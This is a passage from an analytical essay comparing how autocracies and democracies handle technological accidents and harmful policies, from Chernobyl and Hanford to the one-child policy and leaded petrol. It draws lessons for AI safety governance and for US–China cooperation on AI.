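The American government also kept radioactive releases from its weapons programme secret. In December 1949, operators at Hanford, a plutonium plant in Washington state, deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine, apparently to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium production. They didn't warn people living downwind. Hanford's routine operations released far more, roughly 700,000 curies by the late 1950s. The public learned about the 1949 release in 1986, when the Department of Energy published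 thousands of pages of documents in response to requests from journalists and citizens' groups.

Rocky Flats, a factory near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs, had serious fires in 1957 and 1969. After the second fire, independent scientists tested soil outside the plant and found plutonium. Problems continued until the FBI raided the site in 1989. The company that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes.

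Secrecy can also protect both rivals. The Soviet government hid the 1957 explosion of a nuclear waste tank at Mayak for more than 30 years. The CIA learned of it within a few years but didn't tell the American public either.

The Soviet government's false account of Sverdlovsk lasted 13 years, and the American government kept the 1949 Hanford release secret for 37. Two cases can't establish which regime conceals accidents longer, especially since anthrax kills within weeks, while any cancers from radioactive iodine appear years later and are hard to trace. But Americans got the truth out by using courts, newspapers and a freedom-of-information law against a sitting government. Soviet citizens had no such means, and the official admission came only after the state had collapsed. Democratic institutions did little to prevent the American releases, because the people running the plants could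 classify what they were doing.

### Which lessons apply to AI

These histories suggest that the regimes most intent on acquiring a dangerous technology are not always the most able to do so. Suppose personalist regimes are three times as likely as others to start a project, roughly the upper end of Way and Weeks's estimates, but only a third as likely to finish one they start (an invented figure). Both groups would then acquire the technology at the same rate. If every regime that tried could copy the technology, personalist regimes would acquire it three times as often as others.

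Training a frontier model from scratch is a little like building a nuclear bomb, in that it takes scarce equipment, a great deal of money and skilled staff whom a meddling ruler could drive away. A regime like Gaddafi's would probably fail. But unlike a bomb factory, a trained model can be copied. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up one or two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Soviet engineers still had to produce their own plutonium after receiving Fuchs's information, whereas a spy who steals a model's weights has the finished product. The weights of open-weight Chinese models can be downloaded without any theft.

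A government with a stolen model still needs chips to run it, so export controls could restrict what a poor or isolated state can do. Running a few copies might be enough to help a small team design a pathogen, but watching an entire population would take far more computing power. Stolen models also go out of date, so a ruler who wants to stay near the frontier has to keep stealing new ones or learn to train his own. Low state capacity is therefore likely to remain an obstacle to leading in AI, but a much weaker one to misusing it.

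Secret military AI projects are harder to detect than nuclear weapons programmes, which need large reactors or enrichment plants that spies and inspectors can find. Biological weapons are a closer parallel. The Soviet programme hid inside an industry with legitimate products, and a data centre that serves ordinary customers could also run a secret military project. An AI treaty without inspections would have the same weakness as the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

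Copying also changes the risk of accidents. Libya's shortage of engineers would have made a Libyan bomb unsafe, but it also stopped Libya from building one. A government with the same shortage could run a copied AI model without anyone who can test it or notice when it goes wrong.

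## Safety records in nuclear power, aviation and chemicals

Power stations, airlines and chemical plants may be closer parallels to frontier AI than weapons programs are. Governments build weapons in secret, whereas private companies do most frontier AI work and sell the results to the public. Researchers have used the safety records of the three industries to argue both for and against the view that China is an unusually likely source of AI accidents.

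### The claim about China

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in Foreign Affairs' *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023) that the danger of AI accidents "is most severe in China". Drexel and Caleb Withers repeated the claim in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), which gives three reasons: the Communist Party's push to accelerate AI, its record of mishandling crises, and its censorship of information about accidents.

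In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley cited polling in which about four in five Chinese respondents were more optimistic than worried about AI, compared with about 35% of Americans. She didn't think optimism was dangerous by itself, but she worried about what lay behind it: a loose safety culture, a drive to go where more cautious Americans won't, and "disaster amnesia", which sets in when the state suppresses news of accidents to avoid a public backlash. People who speak up have almost no protection. The authorities harassed, detained or discredited people who warned about HIV-contaminated blood in the 1990s, SARS in 2002 and COVID-19 in Wuhan.

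Together these premises describe a loop in which haste causes accidents, fear and censorship keep the public from learning about them, and companies have little reason to slow down without public pressure. If this is right, China should have a poor safety record in any hazardous industry it expands quickly.

According to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that more than 85% of Chinese respondents thought AI more beneficial than harmful, against less than 45% of Americans. The article also warns that optimism and fear can look the same from outside in a population that remembers the mass layoffs of the 1990s. People who rush to adopt AI because they fear losing their jobs may be well aware that it is dangerous.

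Censorship is less complete than the loop implies. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined more than 60 mainland media sources that discussed four Western essays on advanced AI. Many summarised the warnings credibly and with some urgency, although they often left out competition with the United States and the party's control. Chinese readers can therefore learn that AI might be dangerous in general. They might still not hear about an accident at a Chinese developer, and the premise about disaster amnesia depends on whether they would.

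American developers reach each new level of capability first, so most AI accidents would come from China only if Chinese developers were careless enough to outweigh that lead. CNAS lists commercial competition and underinvestment in safety research among the conditions that make AI dangerous, and both exist in the United States.

### Chernobyl

Drexel and Kelley open their essay with Chernobyl. On 26 April 1986, operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. The reactor's power had fallen well below the planned level, and they raised it by withdrawing almost all the control rods, which absorb neutrons and so restrain the reaction. Two design flaws made this extremely dangerous. The reaction sped up when cooling water turned to steam, and the control rods' graphite sections briefly strengthened the reaction in part of the core as the rods went back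 in. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded.

Soviet engineers had seen the problem with the control rods in 1983, during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. Nobody corrected it at Chernobyl or properly warned the operators. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet officials mostly blamed the operators, and experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) largely accepted this. In 1992 the experts revised their view and gave much more weight to the reactor's design.

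Foreign Affairs attributes the Chernobyl disaster to the reactor's design and its operators, and faults the regime mainly for mishandling the crisis. Officials waited about 36 hours to evacuate the nearest town, and the government told the public nothing until monitors in Sweden had detected the radiation. But these failures did not cause the explosion. The secrecy about the control rods' flaw is better evidence for Drexel and Kelley's argument, because the operators might have acted differently if they had known about it.

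American companies have also failed to pass on such warnings. In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned that this could happen again with worse results, but the manufacturer didn't alert other plants. In March 1979, much the same sequence melted about half of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, because the reactor stood inside a strong containment building. Unlike Soviet regulators, American regulators had already made the industry pay for this expensive safeguard, which Chernobyl lacked.

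### Banqiao and Wenzhou

The Banqiao dam in Henan province collapsed in August 1975, after a typhoon brought more than a year's rain in about a day. Dozens of smaller dams also failed. The flood killed about 26,000 people by the official count, and estimates that include deaths from the famine and disease that followed exceed 170,000. A hydrologist, Chen Xing, had recommended more sluice gates for dams in the region, but officials thought him too cautious. The government kept the details secret until 2005.

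The Banqiao dam failure involved haste, a dismissed expert and 30 years of censorship, which is close to what Drexel and Kelley describe. But the censorship affected the public more than the engineers, who studied the 1975 storm and revised the flood standards for large dams. Banqiao also failed in the last years of Mao's rule, so it is weak evidence of how later Chinese governments behave.

On 23 July 2011, a high-speed train in Wenzhou ran into another that had stopped on a viaduct after a lightning strike, killing 40 people. *Wenzhou Crash Shows the Dangers of China's Nuclear Power Ambitions* (Tu and Livingston, 2011) came out within a week, when officials were blaming a badly designed signalling system and undertrained staff. The final inquiry, published that December, also found that the signalling equipment had serious flaws and had been approved carelessly.

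Tu and Livingston's main explanation was that China had imported technology faster than it could train people to run it. A German expert had wanted two to three months of training for the drivers of the country's first 350 km/h train, but their superiors gave them ten days. Corruption may also have contributed. The railways minister had lost his job five months earlier in an investigation that exposed $152 million in bribes, and his successor lowered top speeds over fears that graft had made the new lines unsafe.

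After the crash, officials dismissed three railway chiefs within a day, buried wreckage and reopened the line before investigators had finished. Censors failed to stop users of Weibo, a Chinese microblog, from spreading the news, which provoked nationwide anger. The government has since tightened its control of social media and might now be able to suppress such news. Still, China went on to build the world's largest high-speed network and had no crash of similar size in the next decade. Spain, a democracy with a much smaller network, had a derailment at Santiago de Compostela in 2013 that killed about 80 people.

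Tu and Livingston expected nuclear power to be the next problem. China was building several kinds of foreign reactor at once, and suggested targets for 2020 had risen from 40 gigawatts to more than 100. But the government, though supposedly committed to speed, had already stopped approving new plants in response to the Fukushima accident in March 2011. In 2012 it settled on a target of 58 gigawatts, which it missed.

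### Ding and Li's reply

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, started from a puzzle. China has done very well on safety in some dangerous industries, even though it lacks the free elections, free press and active civil society that are supposed to make them safer. He told Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that supports his research, that China often leads the world on safety measures in fields such as nuclear power and civil aviation. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was helping India, a democracy, improve its air safety, it held up China as a model.

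Ding and Li developed the argument in an article that the *Review of International Political Economy* accepted in January 2026. They used process tracing to study China's nuclear power, aviation and chemical industries. This method reconstructs how events unfolded within a case and checks whether the proposed cause left evidence at each step. They argue that international industry associations did much of what democratic institutions are usually credited with doing for safety.

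Their basic figure for nuclear power is 407 reactor-years to 2020 without an event above Level 2 on the international scale. A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. Level 2 is an incident with little or no effect outside the plant. The scale runs to 7, the rating of both Chernobyl and Fukushima.

China's clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A Dialogue Earth article, which warned that a Chinese nuclear disaster was likely by 2030, noted that Japan's major accident came after 1,442 reactor-years. If Chinese reactors had major accidents at that rate, the expected number in 407 reactor-years would be 407/1,442, or 0.28, and the chance of having none would be e^−0.28, about 75%. So China would probably have had a clean record even if its reactors were no safer than Japan's. Being 95% confident that the Chinese rate is lower would require about 4,300 reactor-years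 without a major accident, or 86 years for a fleet of 50 reactors.

More frequent events give more information. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which the industry set up in 1989 in response to Chernobyl, collects indicators such as unplanned automatic shutdowns and workers' radiation doses. Ding and Li compared Chinese plants with a fixed standard, which shows whether the plants have improved over time, and with standards that change every year, which show whether they have kept up with the rest of the industry. Using both helps distinguish Chinese progress from a worldwide trend.

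Serious problems can still exist below Level 2. Kyodo News' *Over 200 defects, concerns found at Chinese nuclear plants* counted at least 200 cases of defective construction or other trouble between 2011 and 2024, including problems with the piping design of an American reactor. The cases come from the Chinese authorities' own reports, which is evidence that inspectors were finding and recording faults. Von Hippel and Williams name He Zuoxiu, a former government nuclear physicist, among the experts who questioned China's nuclear expansion, which suggests that insiders could voice criticism.

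### Why a strong firm would help a weak one

Nuclear operators usually lose when a competitor has an accident, whereas companies in most industries gain, because the public and the government turn against nuclear power as a whole. Fukushima led China to halt approvals of new reactors and Germany to close eight reactors within months, although none of the eight belonged to the company responsible. Ding makes the same point about airlines, where one airline's crash damages trust in the others.

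An invented example shows how this changes the incentives. Suppose a well-run company would lose $10 billion if a badly run one had a major accident, and that sending engineers and training staff would cut the chance of that accident by 1 percentage point. The help is worth $100 million to the well-run company. If the accident would instead bring it $1 billion of new business, the same help would reduce its expected profit by $10 million, in addition to what it spent on providing the help.

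WANO acts on this shared interest through inspections. Teams from other operators visit a plant, watch it at work and tell its management what they found. Between 2016 and 2018, Chinese plants had 29 WANO peer reviews and three reviews by the IAEA, an intergovernmental body, so most of the outside scrutiny came from other operators rather than through agreements between governments. The count doesn't show how much safer the reviews made the plants.

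The reviews are confidential, which Ding thinks makes them more effective. A manager whose plant compares badly with others will hide the data if journalists would see it, but may share it with other engineers, whose respect he also wants. An autocracy can accept this arrangement because nobody has to publish anything embarrassing. The reviews require managers who care what foreign colleagues think and superiors who let them take part, but not a free press.

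Chinese aviation reached a similar result by harsher means. American regulators get pilots and technicians to report mistakes by protecting those who do. In China, Ding found, people were afraid to report, and the authorities responded by punishing those who stayed silent. Suppose a pilot expects a penalty of 10 for reporting an error, and has a 20% chance of getting caught if he hides it. He will report only if the penalty for hiding it is above 50. With a 2% chance of getting caught, that penalty would have to be above 500. Punishing silence therefore works only where somebody else can detect the error. This is fairly easy in aviation, because flight recorders capture almost everything the crew does. Detecting an unreported failure inside an AI company would be much harder, unless inspectors could read its internal logs.

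Of the three industries, chemicals support the argument least. In August 2015, explosions at a warehouse in the port of Tianjin killed 173 people. The company that ran the warehouse had stored far more hazardous material than the rules allowed, close to apartment blocks, and had used connections with officials to get its permits. Few people outside the industry could have named the company, and its failure didn't threaten the survival of chemical firms elsewhere, so those firms had little reason to help it. The industry does have a voluntary safety programme, Responsible Care, which began in Canada in the 1980s. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that American members of the programme were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. They attributed this to the lack of penalties for members who did nothing.

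The American nuclear industry's association, founded after Three Mile Island, has done better. It is backed by a powerful federal regulator that can shut a plant that ignores its peers. China's nuclear operators are a few large state-owned companies, and other researchers also consider their regulator unusually strong by Chinese standards. Their reactors are mostly new, which could explain part of the good record. Ding and Li's evidence therefore comes largely from a capable part of a capable state. It suggests that autocracy doesn't prevent good safety, but it gives little reason to expect good safety in weakly governed countries.

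### Disclosure and access

Ding and Li acknowledge that governments rate their own nuclear events on the international scale, so reporting bias could make the Chinese record look better than it is. Ding also told Schmidt Sciences that associations are hard to study when they keep their reviews secret from the public and researchers. He relied partly on interviews, in which people involved in an association may overstate its influence.

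A reactor accident that released a lot of radiation would set off detectors abroad, as Chernobyl did, and nobody can conceal an airliner crash for long, but the cause is easier to withhold. A China Eastern jet crashed in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board and ending more than 11 years without a fatal crash of a Chinese passenger jet. Three years later, investigators had not published a final report. Other airlines can't learn much from a crash that nobody has explained to them, so secrecy on this scale also undermines the associations.

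### Fukushima, Bhopal and the 737 MAX

The worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl happened in Japan, a rich democracy with a capable state. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and disabled nearly all its backup generators, and three reactors melted down. The operator, TEPCO, had built the plant's defences for a wave of less than 6 metres. In 2008 it calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but decided to study the matter further.

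The Japanese parliament's commission of inquiry called the 2011 Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion between TEPCO, the regulators and the government. Japan had also protected whistleblowers poorly. In 2000, an inspector who had worked at the plant told the authorities that TEPCO had falsified safety records, and the regulator gave his name to the company. After the meltdowns, TEPCO's president told staff not to use the word "meltdown", and the company avoided it for two months.

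Fukushima is also a problem for Ding and Li's argument, because the plant's operator, TEPCO, belonged to WANO. WANO's peer reviewers had concentrated on how well staff ran a plant and paid little attention to whether its design could survive a rare flood. A plant's record on unplanned shutdowns doesn't show whether it could withstand a wave that disables every safeguard at once. WANO widened its reviews after the accident. An association for AI developers could have the same weakness, since it would probably be best at reducing the everyday failures that its members already understand.

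At Bhopal, in central India, about 40 tonnes of toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant on the night of 2 December 1984. The state government later confirmed 3,787 deaths, and many estimates are several times higher. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the firm that ran the plant. To save money, managers had switched off the refrigeration that kept the chemical stable, and other safety equipment was out of service. A local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, had been publishing warnings of a disaster since 1982. India's press was free enough to print them, but the state didn't have the inspectors, or perhaps the will, to act on them. The case fits the finding from natural disasters that democracy helps most where the administration works.

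Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left this software out of the pilots' manuals, and the FAA had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing employees. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the 737 MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

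China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash, before any other major aviation authority. The United States did so two days later, after most of the world. China's response supports the idea that an autocracy can stop a dangerous technology quickly, but China was grounding a foreign product during a trade dispute, so its leaders had little to lose. In the United States, Boeing was a national champion with allies in government, and the regulator depended on its expertise. American AI developers are in a similar position today.

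Democratic institutions did better after the accidents than before them. The Japanese commission questioned the prime minister in public, and congressional investigators published Boeing employees' internal messages. Such investigations will help less with AI if the first serious accident is too large to recover from.

### Would the same arrangement work for AI?

AI developers share a reputation only in part. A serious accident at one American developer could bring strict rules for all of them, which gives each a reason to care about the others' safety. But a developer with a reputation for caution might gain customers from a careless rival's accident. Developers in different countries might also not share this interest. If a Chinese model caused a disaster, American politicians might ban Chinese models and urge their own companies to go faster, and Chinese officials could respond the same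 way to a disaster caused by an American model. Chernobyl convinced nuclear operators that an accident anywhere would hurt them all. In his interview with Schmidt Sciences, Ding noted that AI had not had an accident with severe loss of life, and that in other industries such accidents have usually led to new safety bodies.

Boeing and Airbus had a commercial reason to help Chinese airlines improve safety, because they were selling them planes. Reactor vendors had the same reason to help Chinese nuclear operators. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so helping Chinese developers improve safety would do little for their sales.

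The lack of a common safety indicator for AI is a bigger gap. Nuclear operators have counted unplanned shutdowns for decades, and a shutdown means much the same thing at every reactor. AI test results are harder to compare, because a test that is informative this year may be too easy next year, and a developer can train a model to pass it. Ding found Chinese groups working on their own safety evaluations, including ways to tell whether a model could lie to its users. If American and Chinese developers measure different things, neither can tell whose safety is weaker. Counts of security breaches, or of cases in which a model evaded its developer's controls, might stay comparable for longer if everyone used the same definitions.

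AI does not yet have an equivalent of WANO, which works because the engineers who run one nuclear plant inspect another. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research and information about threats. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and none of the six is Chinese. China has the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the result of years of effort by well-connected experts, including Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, the country's only Turing Award winner. Their access to both the Chinese leadership and foreign researchers makes the association useful for diplomacy, but it is not a substitute for peer inspection.

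Inspecting a competitor's AI laboratory would be much more sensitive than inspecting its power station. Power stations use designs that vendors already sell, but a visitor to an AI developer might learn training methods worth billions of dollars and possibly of military value. Export controls could also make it illegal to share some of what a useful review would cover. Developers could start with something narrower, such as confidential reports of serious incidents that describe what went wrong without revealing how they built the model.

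Drexel and Ding would draw different policy lessons from this evidence. In the interview with Webster, Drexel doubted that China would follow international norms without solid verification, and favoured monitoring Chinese laboratories and restricting their access to advanced chips. Ding's research suggests bringing Chinese developers into the same associations as American ones. A government could try both, since it can restrict chips without banning the exchange of incident reports. But the two policies may conflict, because Chinese companies will be less willing to admit their failures to American ones if they think Washington will use the admissions to justify further controls.

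## Harmful technology policies that lasted

A harmful policy can continue for decades after scientists have shown the harm. If this kind of lock-in is more common in autocracies, a bad decision about AI would do more damage there, even if autocrats made no more bad decisions than elected leaders.

### How policies become hard to reverse

Economists studied lock-in as a choice between rival technologies. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) modelled buyers who arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Some buyers naturally prefer technology A and others B.

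Suppose a buyer values technology B at 10 and technology A at 6, and each earlier sale of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for her. Once A has sold over 40 more units than B, she buys A despite her preference for B, and so does everyone after her. When A leads by 41 units, a subsidy of just over 0.1 would get her to buy B. When A leads by 1,000, the subsidy would have to exceed 96. A few chance sales can therefore decide which technology wins, and Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not change the result. The earlier *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) showed that the inferior technology can win even when every buyer chooses rationally.

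*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) applied this theory to civilian reactors. According to Nuclear Engineering International, gas-cooled designs seemed likely to dominate early on, but most reactors today use ordinary water. Cowan says this design has a reputation as inferior. The US Navy had adopted it early for submarines and paid for much of its development, so the design had a large head start when a civilian market emerged. Whether it is inferior is hard to test, because no rival design has had as much money or operating experience.

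Increasing returns work in much the same way under any government, but other causes of lock-in depend more on politics. Suppose that each year a policy earns ten companies $100 million each and costs 100 million people $20 each. It does twice as much harm as good, but each company will pay for lobbyists, while hardly any of the people who lose $20 will write a letter to object. In an autocracy, the organised beneficiaries may be a ministry or the police. A leader who has staked his reputation on a policy also loses authority by dropping it. And if he punishes critics, experts who privately agree with the critics may never learn how many others do.

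### Lysenko and Soviet biology

Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, claimed that chilling seeds before sowing would greatly increase harvests and that plants pass on traits they acquire from their surroundings. He dismissed genetics as bourgeois science. In 1936, plant scientists published trials from dozens of sites in which chilling wheat seed barely increased yields. That December, geneticists argued against him at a public conference.

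Criticizing Lysenko soon became dangerous. The secret police arrested Lysenko's best-known opponent, the botanist Nikolai Vavilov, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In 1948 Stalin personally edited the speech in which Lysenko announced that the party supported his doctrine. Universities stopped teaching genetics and dismissed many who had taught it.

Lysenko remained influential after Stalin died in 1953. About 300 scientists signed a letter against him in 1955, but Nikita Khrushchev, who wanted quick gains in farming, kept supporting him. Lysenko lost control of the Institute of Genetics only in 1965, 29 years after the wheat trials and a few months after Khrushchev's rivals removed Khrushchev from power.

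Soviet physicists, whom Stalin needed for the bomb, escaped similar treatment. A ruler can easily tell whether bomb designers know what they are doing, because a bomb either explodes or doesn't. Bad agricultural science was harder to detect, since a poor harvest could be due to bad weather and local officials could report it as a good one. Bad science is therefore likely to last longest where rulers have trouble seeing its failures.

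### The Great Leap Forward

Chinese officials borrowed some of Lysenko's ideas during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt at rapid industrialisation from 1958. They ordered farmers to plant seedlings very close together, on the theory that plants of the same species don't compete. Many of the crowded plants died, while officials reported record harvests. The famine that followed killed between 16.5 and 45 million people.

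Bad farming methods can't fully explain these deaths. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculated that rural areas still had about 2,300 calories per person per day after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, nearly three times the 804 they estimate people needed to survive. The food must have been very unevenly distributed. They also found that death rates were higher in more productive regions, which was not the case in other years.

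They attribute this to the government setting each region's grain quota in advance, based on past harvests, and taking a larger share from productive regions. Suppose a fertile district normally harvests 300 kg of grain per person and a poor one 220 kg. The state wants to leave everyone with 200 kg, so it sets quotas of 100 kg and 20 kg. If both harvests fall by 15%, the fertile district has 255 kg and keeps 155 kg after meeting its quota. The poor one has 187 kg and keeps 167 kg, so its people have more to eat despite growing less.

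By this estimate, the quota system accounts for 32–43% of the deaths. Official harvest figures from the period are unreliable, so Meng and colleagues reconstructed production from weather and land quality. They also checked the pattern of deaths against the number of survivors from each birth year in the 1990 census.

Meng and colleagues attribute the rigid quotas partly to weak state capacity, since the central government couldn't learn about a bad harvest quickly enough to adjust them. The state could nonetheless take grain from almost every village, without knowing how much each had left. This lack of information got worse after July 1959, when the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap in a letter to Mao. Mao removed him and started a campaign against people with similar views, which gave officials another reason to hide shortages.

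The government began a systematic response in the summer of 1960 and ended the famine in 1961 by sending grain to the countryside and importing more. Most of the deaths came in the roughly two years between Peng's letter and the end of the famine. The state cut its share of the harvest from a peak of almost 30% to about 10% by 1965 but otherwise kept the procurement system largely unchanged. It blamed the famine on the weather and corrupt local officials.

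### The one-child policy

China's one-child policy came from a highly respected scientist, Song Jian, whereas Lysenko rose by attacking established science. Song was a Soviet-trained missile specialist whose patron, Qian Xuesen, had been Mao's trusted science adviser, according to UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010). *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), by the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, reconstructs Song's role. Between 1978 and 1980, he adapted population models from the Club of Rome, a Western group that had warned of global overpopulation, and persuaded China's leaders that one child per couple was the only solution. Greenhalgh's *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy* (2003) therefore traces the policy's core ideas to Western science rather than communist ideology.

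Song's computer made his case more persuasive. Liang Zhongtang, a self-taught demographer, told Marketplace (2010) that at a conference in Chengdu in 1979, Song could project a century of population figures within an hour, when almost nobody else had a computer. The national director of family planning was captivated. Liang had been warning, correctly, that the policy would lead to an ageing population and a shortage of workers, and that farmers wouldn't comply. But he had no comparable machine, and people criticised him as soon as he made his views public. China's leaders had taken expert advice, as competent leaders should, but Song's expertise was in missiles.

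The policy may also have been largely unnecessary. As much as three-quarters of the fall in China's fertility since 1970 came before the policy began, according to *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015). Much of that earlier fall took place during another coercive campaign, which limited urban couples to two children and rural couples to three. The family planning commission nevertheless credited its policy with preventing 400 million births. It got this figure by comparing actual births with a projection of the 1950 to 1970 trend, so the figure includes the effect of the steep fertility decline of the 1970s.

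Chinese leaders had evidence from their own country that a looser rule would work. From the mid-1980s, several rural counties with about eight million people allowed every couple to have two children if they spaced the births. Liang, who had persuaded the government to include Yicheng county, said its birth rate in the 2000 census was below the national average. *The Experiment of Eight Million People* (Riley, 2017) describes several occasions when the government seemed close to extending the two-child rule nationwide but didn't, even after demographers submitted formal proposals in 2004 and 2009.

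Defenders of China's one-child policy warned that births would jump if the government relaxed it. In Marketplace's *It has to be kept unchanged at this time* (2010), one defender cited a survey in which 57% of women said they preferred a two-child policy. In 2013, the government let couples have a second child if one partner was an only child, but fewer than 15% of those eligible applied.

Tsao and Wei's *Why Does China's Birth Control Policy Persist So Long?* attributes the policy's persistence to bureaucratic obstruction, vested interests and a lack of social science knowledge. Local family planning offices had a financial interest in the policy because they used some of the fines for unauthorised births to cover their basic costs. One demographer estimated that these fines totalled $330 billion, according to Time's *Why China Needs More Children*. In March 2013, the government merged the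 family planning commission into the health ministry. It relaxed the policy that November and allowed all couples two children in 2015, about 36 years after Liang's warnings.

Brookings' *Population, Policy, and Politics* notes that China's one-child policy lasted longer than its creators expected. Its effects may last even longer. Peng Xizhe, a government adviser, told the Los Angeles Times in 2004 that low fertility is very hard to raise again. He seems to have been right, since China's annual births roughly halved between 2016 and 2023. The policy is probably only part of the reason, because fertility has also collapsed in South Korea, which never had a one-child limit.

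### Leaded petrol and asbestos

American companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to make engines run smoothly. In October 1924, five workers died and dozens fell ill at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive. At a government conference the following May, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would poison the public too slowly for anyone to notice in time. A federal committee found no good reason for a ban but recommended further research. The industry funded most of that research for the next four decades.

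Critics of leaded petrol didn't go to prison. Clair Patterson, a geochemist, argued in 1965 that ordinary Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. He reportedly lost research contracts as a result, but he kept his university post and continued to publish. In 1979, Herbert Needleman and colleagues found that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests.

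Much of the pressure to remove lead came from a rule aimed at other pollutants. Carmakers fitted catalytic converters to comply with the Clean Air Act of 1970, and leaded petrol ruins these devices. General Motors had helped to introduce leaded petrol, but now it needed petrol stations to sell the unleaded kind. This split the industry and made further limits easier to impose. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the remaining lead content by about 90%, and a ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

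Asbestos use lasted even longer. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported its dangers in 1898, and a government study in 1930 found lung scarring in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined. Parliament regulated the dustiest factories the next year, but Britain didn't ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. In the United States, manufacturers agreed in the 1930s to keep medical findings secret, and their letters about it became public through lawsuits four decades later.

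The EPA banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, and the agency didn't ban the last type still in use until 2024. The appeals court was a veto holder that protected a harmful product, but other courts made asbestos very expensive to sell by awarding damages to sick workers. By 2000, American consumption had fallen by about 98% from its 1973 peak.

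### Do autocracies keep bad policies longer?

China's zero-COVID policy is the best-known recent example of a sudden reversal. The policy had saved many lives, but after the more infectious Omicron variant arrived, it required constant lockdowns. Shanghai's lasted two months in the spring of 2022. In May, the head of the World Health Organization called the policy unsustainable, and Chinese censors removed his remarks. Xi Jinping had tied his reputation to the policy and defended it at the party congress that October. Protests broke out in late November, and on 7 December the government dropped most of the controls. The virus was already spreading out of control in several cities, so the protests may not have been the main cause of the reversal.

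The table below counts the years to reversal from both the first serious warning and the date by which there was strong evidence of harm. For the one-child policy, the second date is the 2000 census, which showed that fertility was far below the level needed to replace the population.

| Case | First serious warning | Strong evidence | Main reversal | Years from warning | Years from strong evidence |
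|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lysenkoism, Soviet Union | 1936 | 1936 | 1965 | 29 | 29 |
| Great Leap Forward, China | 1959 | 1959 | 1961 | 2 | 2 |
| One-child policy, China | 1979 | 2000 | 2015 | 36 | 15 |
| Zero-COVID after Omicron, China | 2022 | 2022 | 2022 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1925 | 1979 | 1996 | 71 | 17 |
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898 | 1930 | 1999 | 101 | 69 |

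These cases don't suggest that autocracies take longer to correct mistakes. They also show that duration is a poor measure of harm, since the Great Leap Forward lasted only a few years and killed tens of millions of people. The comparison is slightly unfair to the democracies, though, because evidence of asbestos's harm emerged more slowly. Asbestos can take decades to cause cancer, whereas famine kills within months. The autocracies also imposed their policies on people, while the democracies failed to ban a product that private companies were selling.

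The idea that autocracies hold a policy rigidly and then reverse it abruptly fits zero-COVID well and Lysenkoism fairly well, but it doesn't fit the one-child policy. The government began adding exceptions in 1984, and by some estimates fewer than half of couples were subject to a strict one-child limit by 2000. Riley also rejects the common view that the 2015 change was abrupt.

Better evidence for the idea comes from government budgets. In 2017, Frank Baumgartner and colleagues compared spending in Brazil, Malta, Russia and Turkey under democratic and authoritarian rule. Under authoritarian rule, budgets stayed nearly the same for longer and then changed more sharply. The researchers suggest that authoritarian governments notice problems late because they get less information from society. An abrupt reversal can also do harm. When China ended zero-COVID, only about 40% of people over 80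 had received a vaccine booster.

A list of famous failures is a biased sample, because historians rarely write about mistakes that governments corrected within a year. If one regime reverses 20% of its remaining bad policies each year and another reverses 10%, their bad policies last an average of five and ten years. But if historians study only the policies that lasted more than 20 years, they will find averages of about 25 and 30 years, and the second regime's mistakes will seem to last only a fifth longer rather than twice as long. Autocracies may also have hidden some failures so well that they never became famous.

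Comparing many countries' responses to the same hazard is one way to avoid this bias. *Environmentalism, Democracy, and Pollution Control* (Fredriksson, Neumayer and colleagues, 2005) studied the legal limit on lead in petrol in 104 countries in 1996. It split democracy into participation, the share of the population that votes, and competition, the share of votes that go to parties other than the largest. Cuba, for example, scores high on participation but low on competition.

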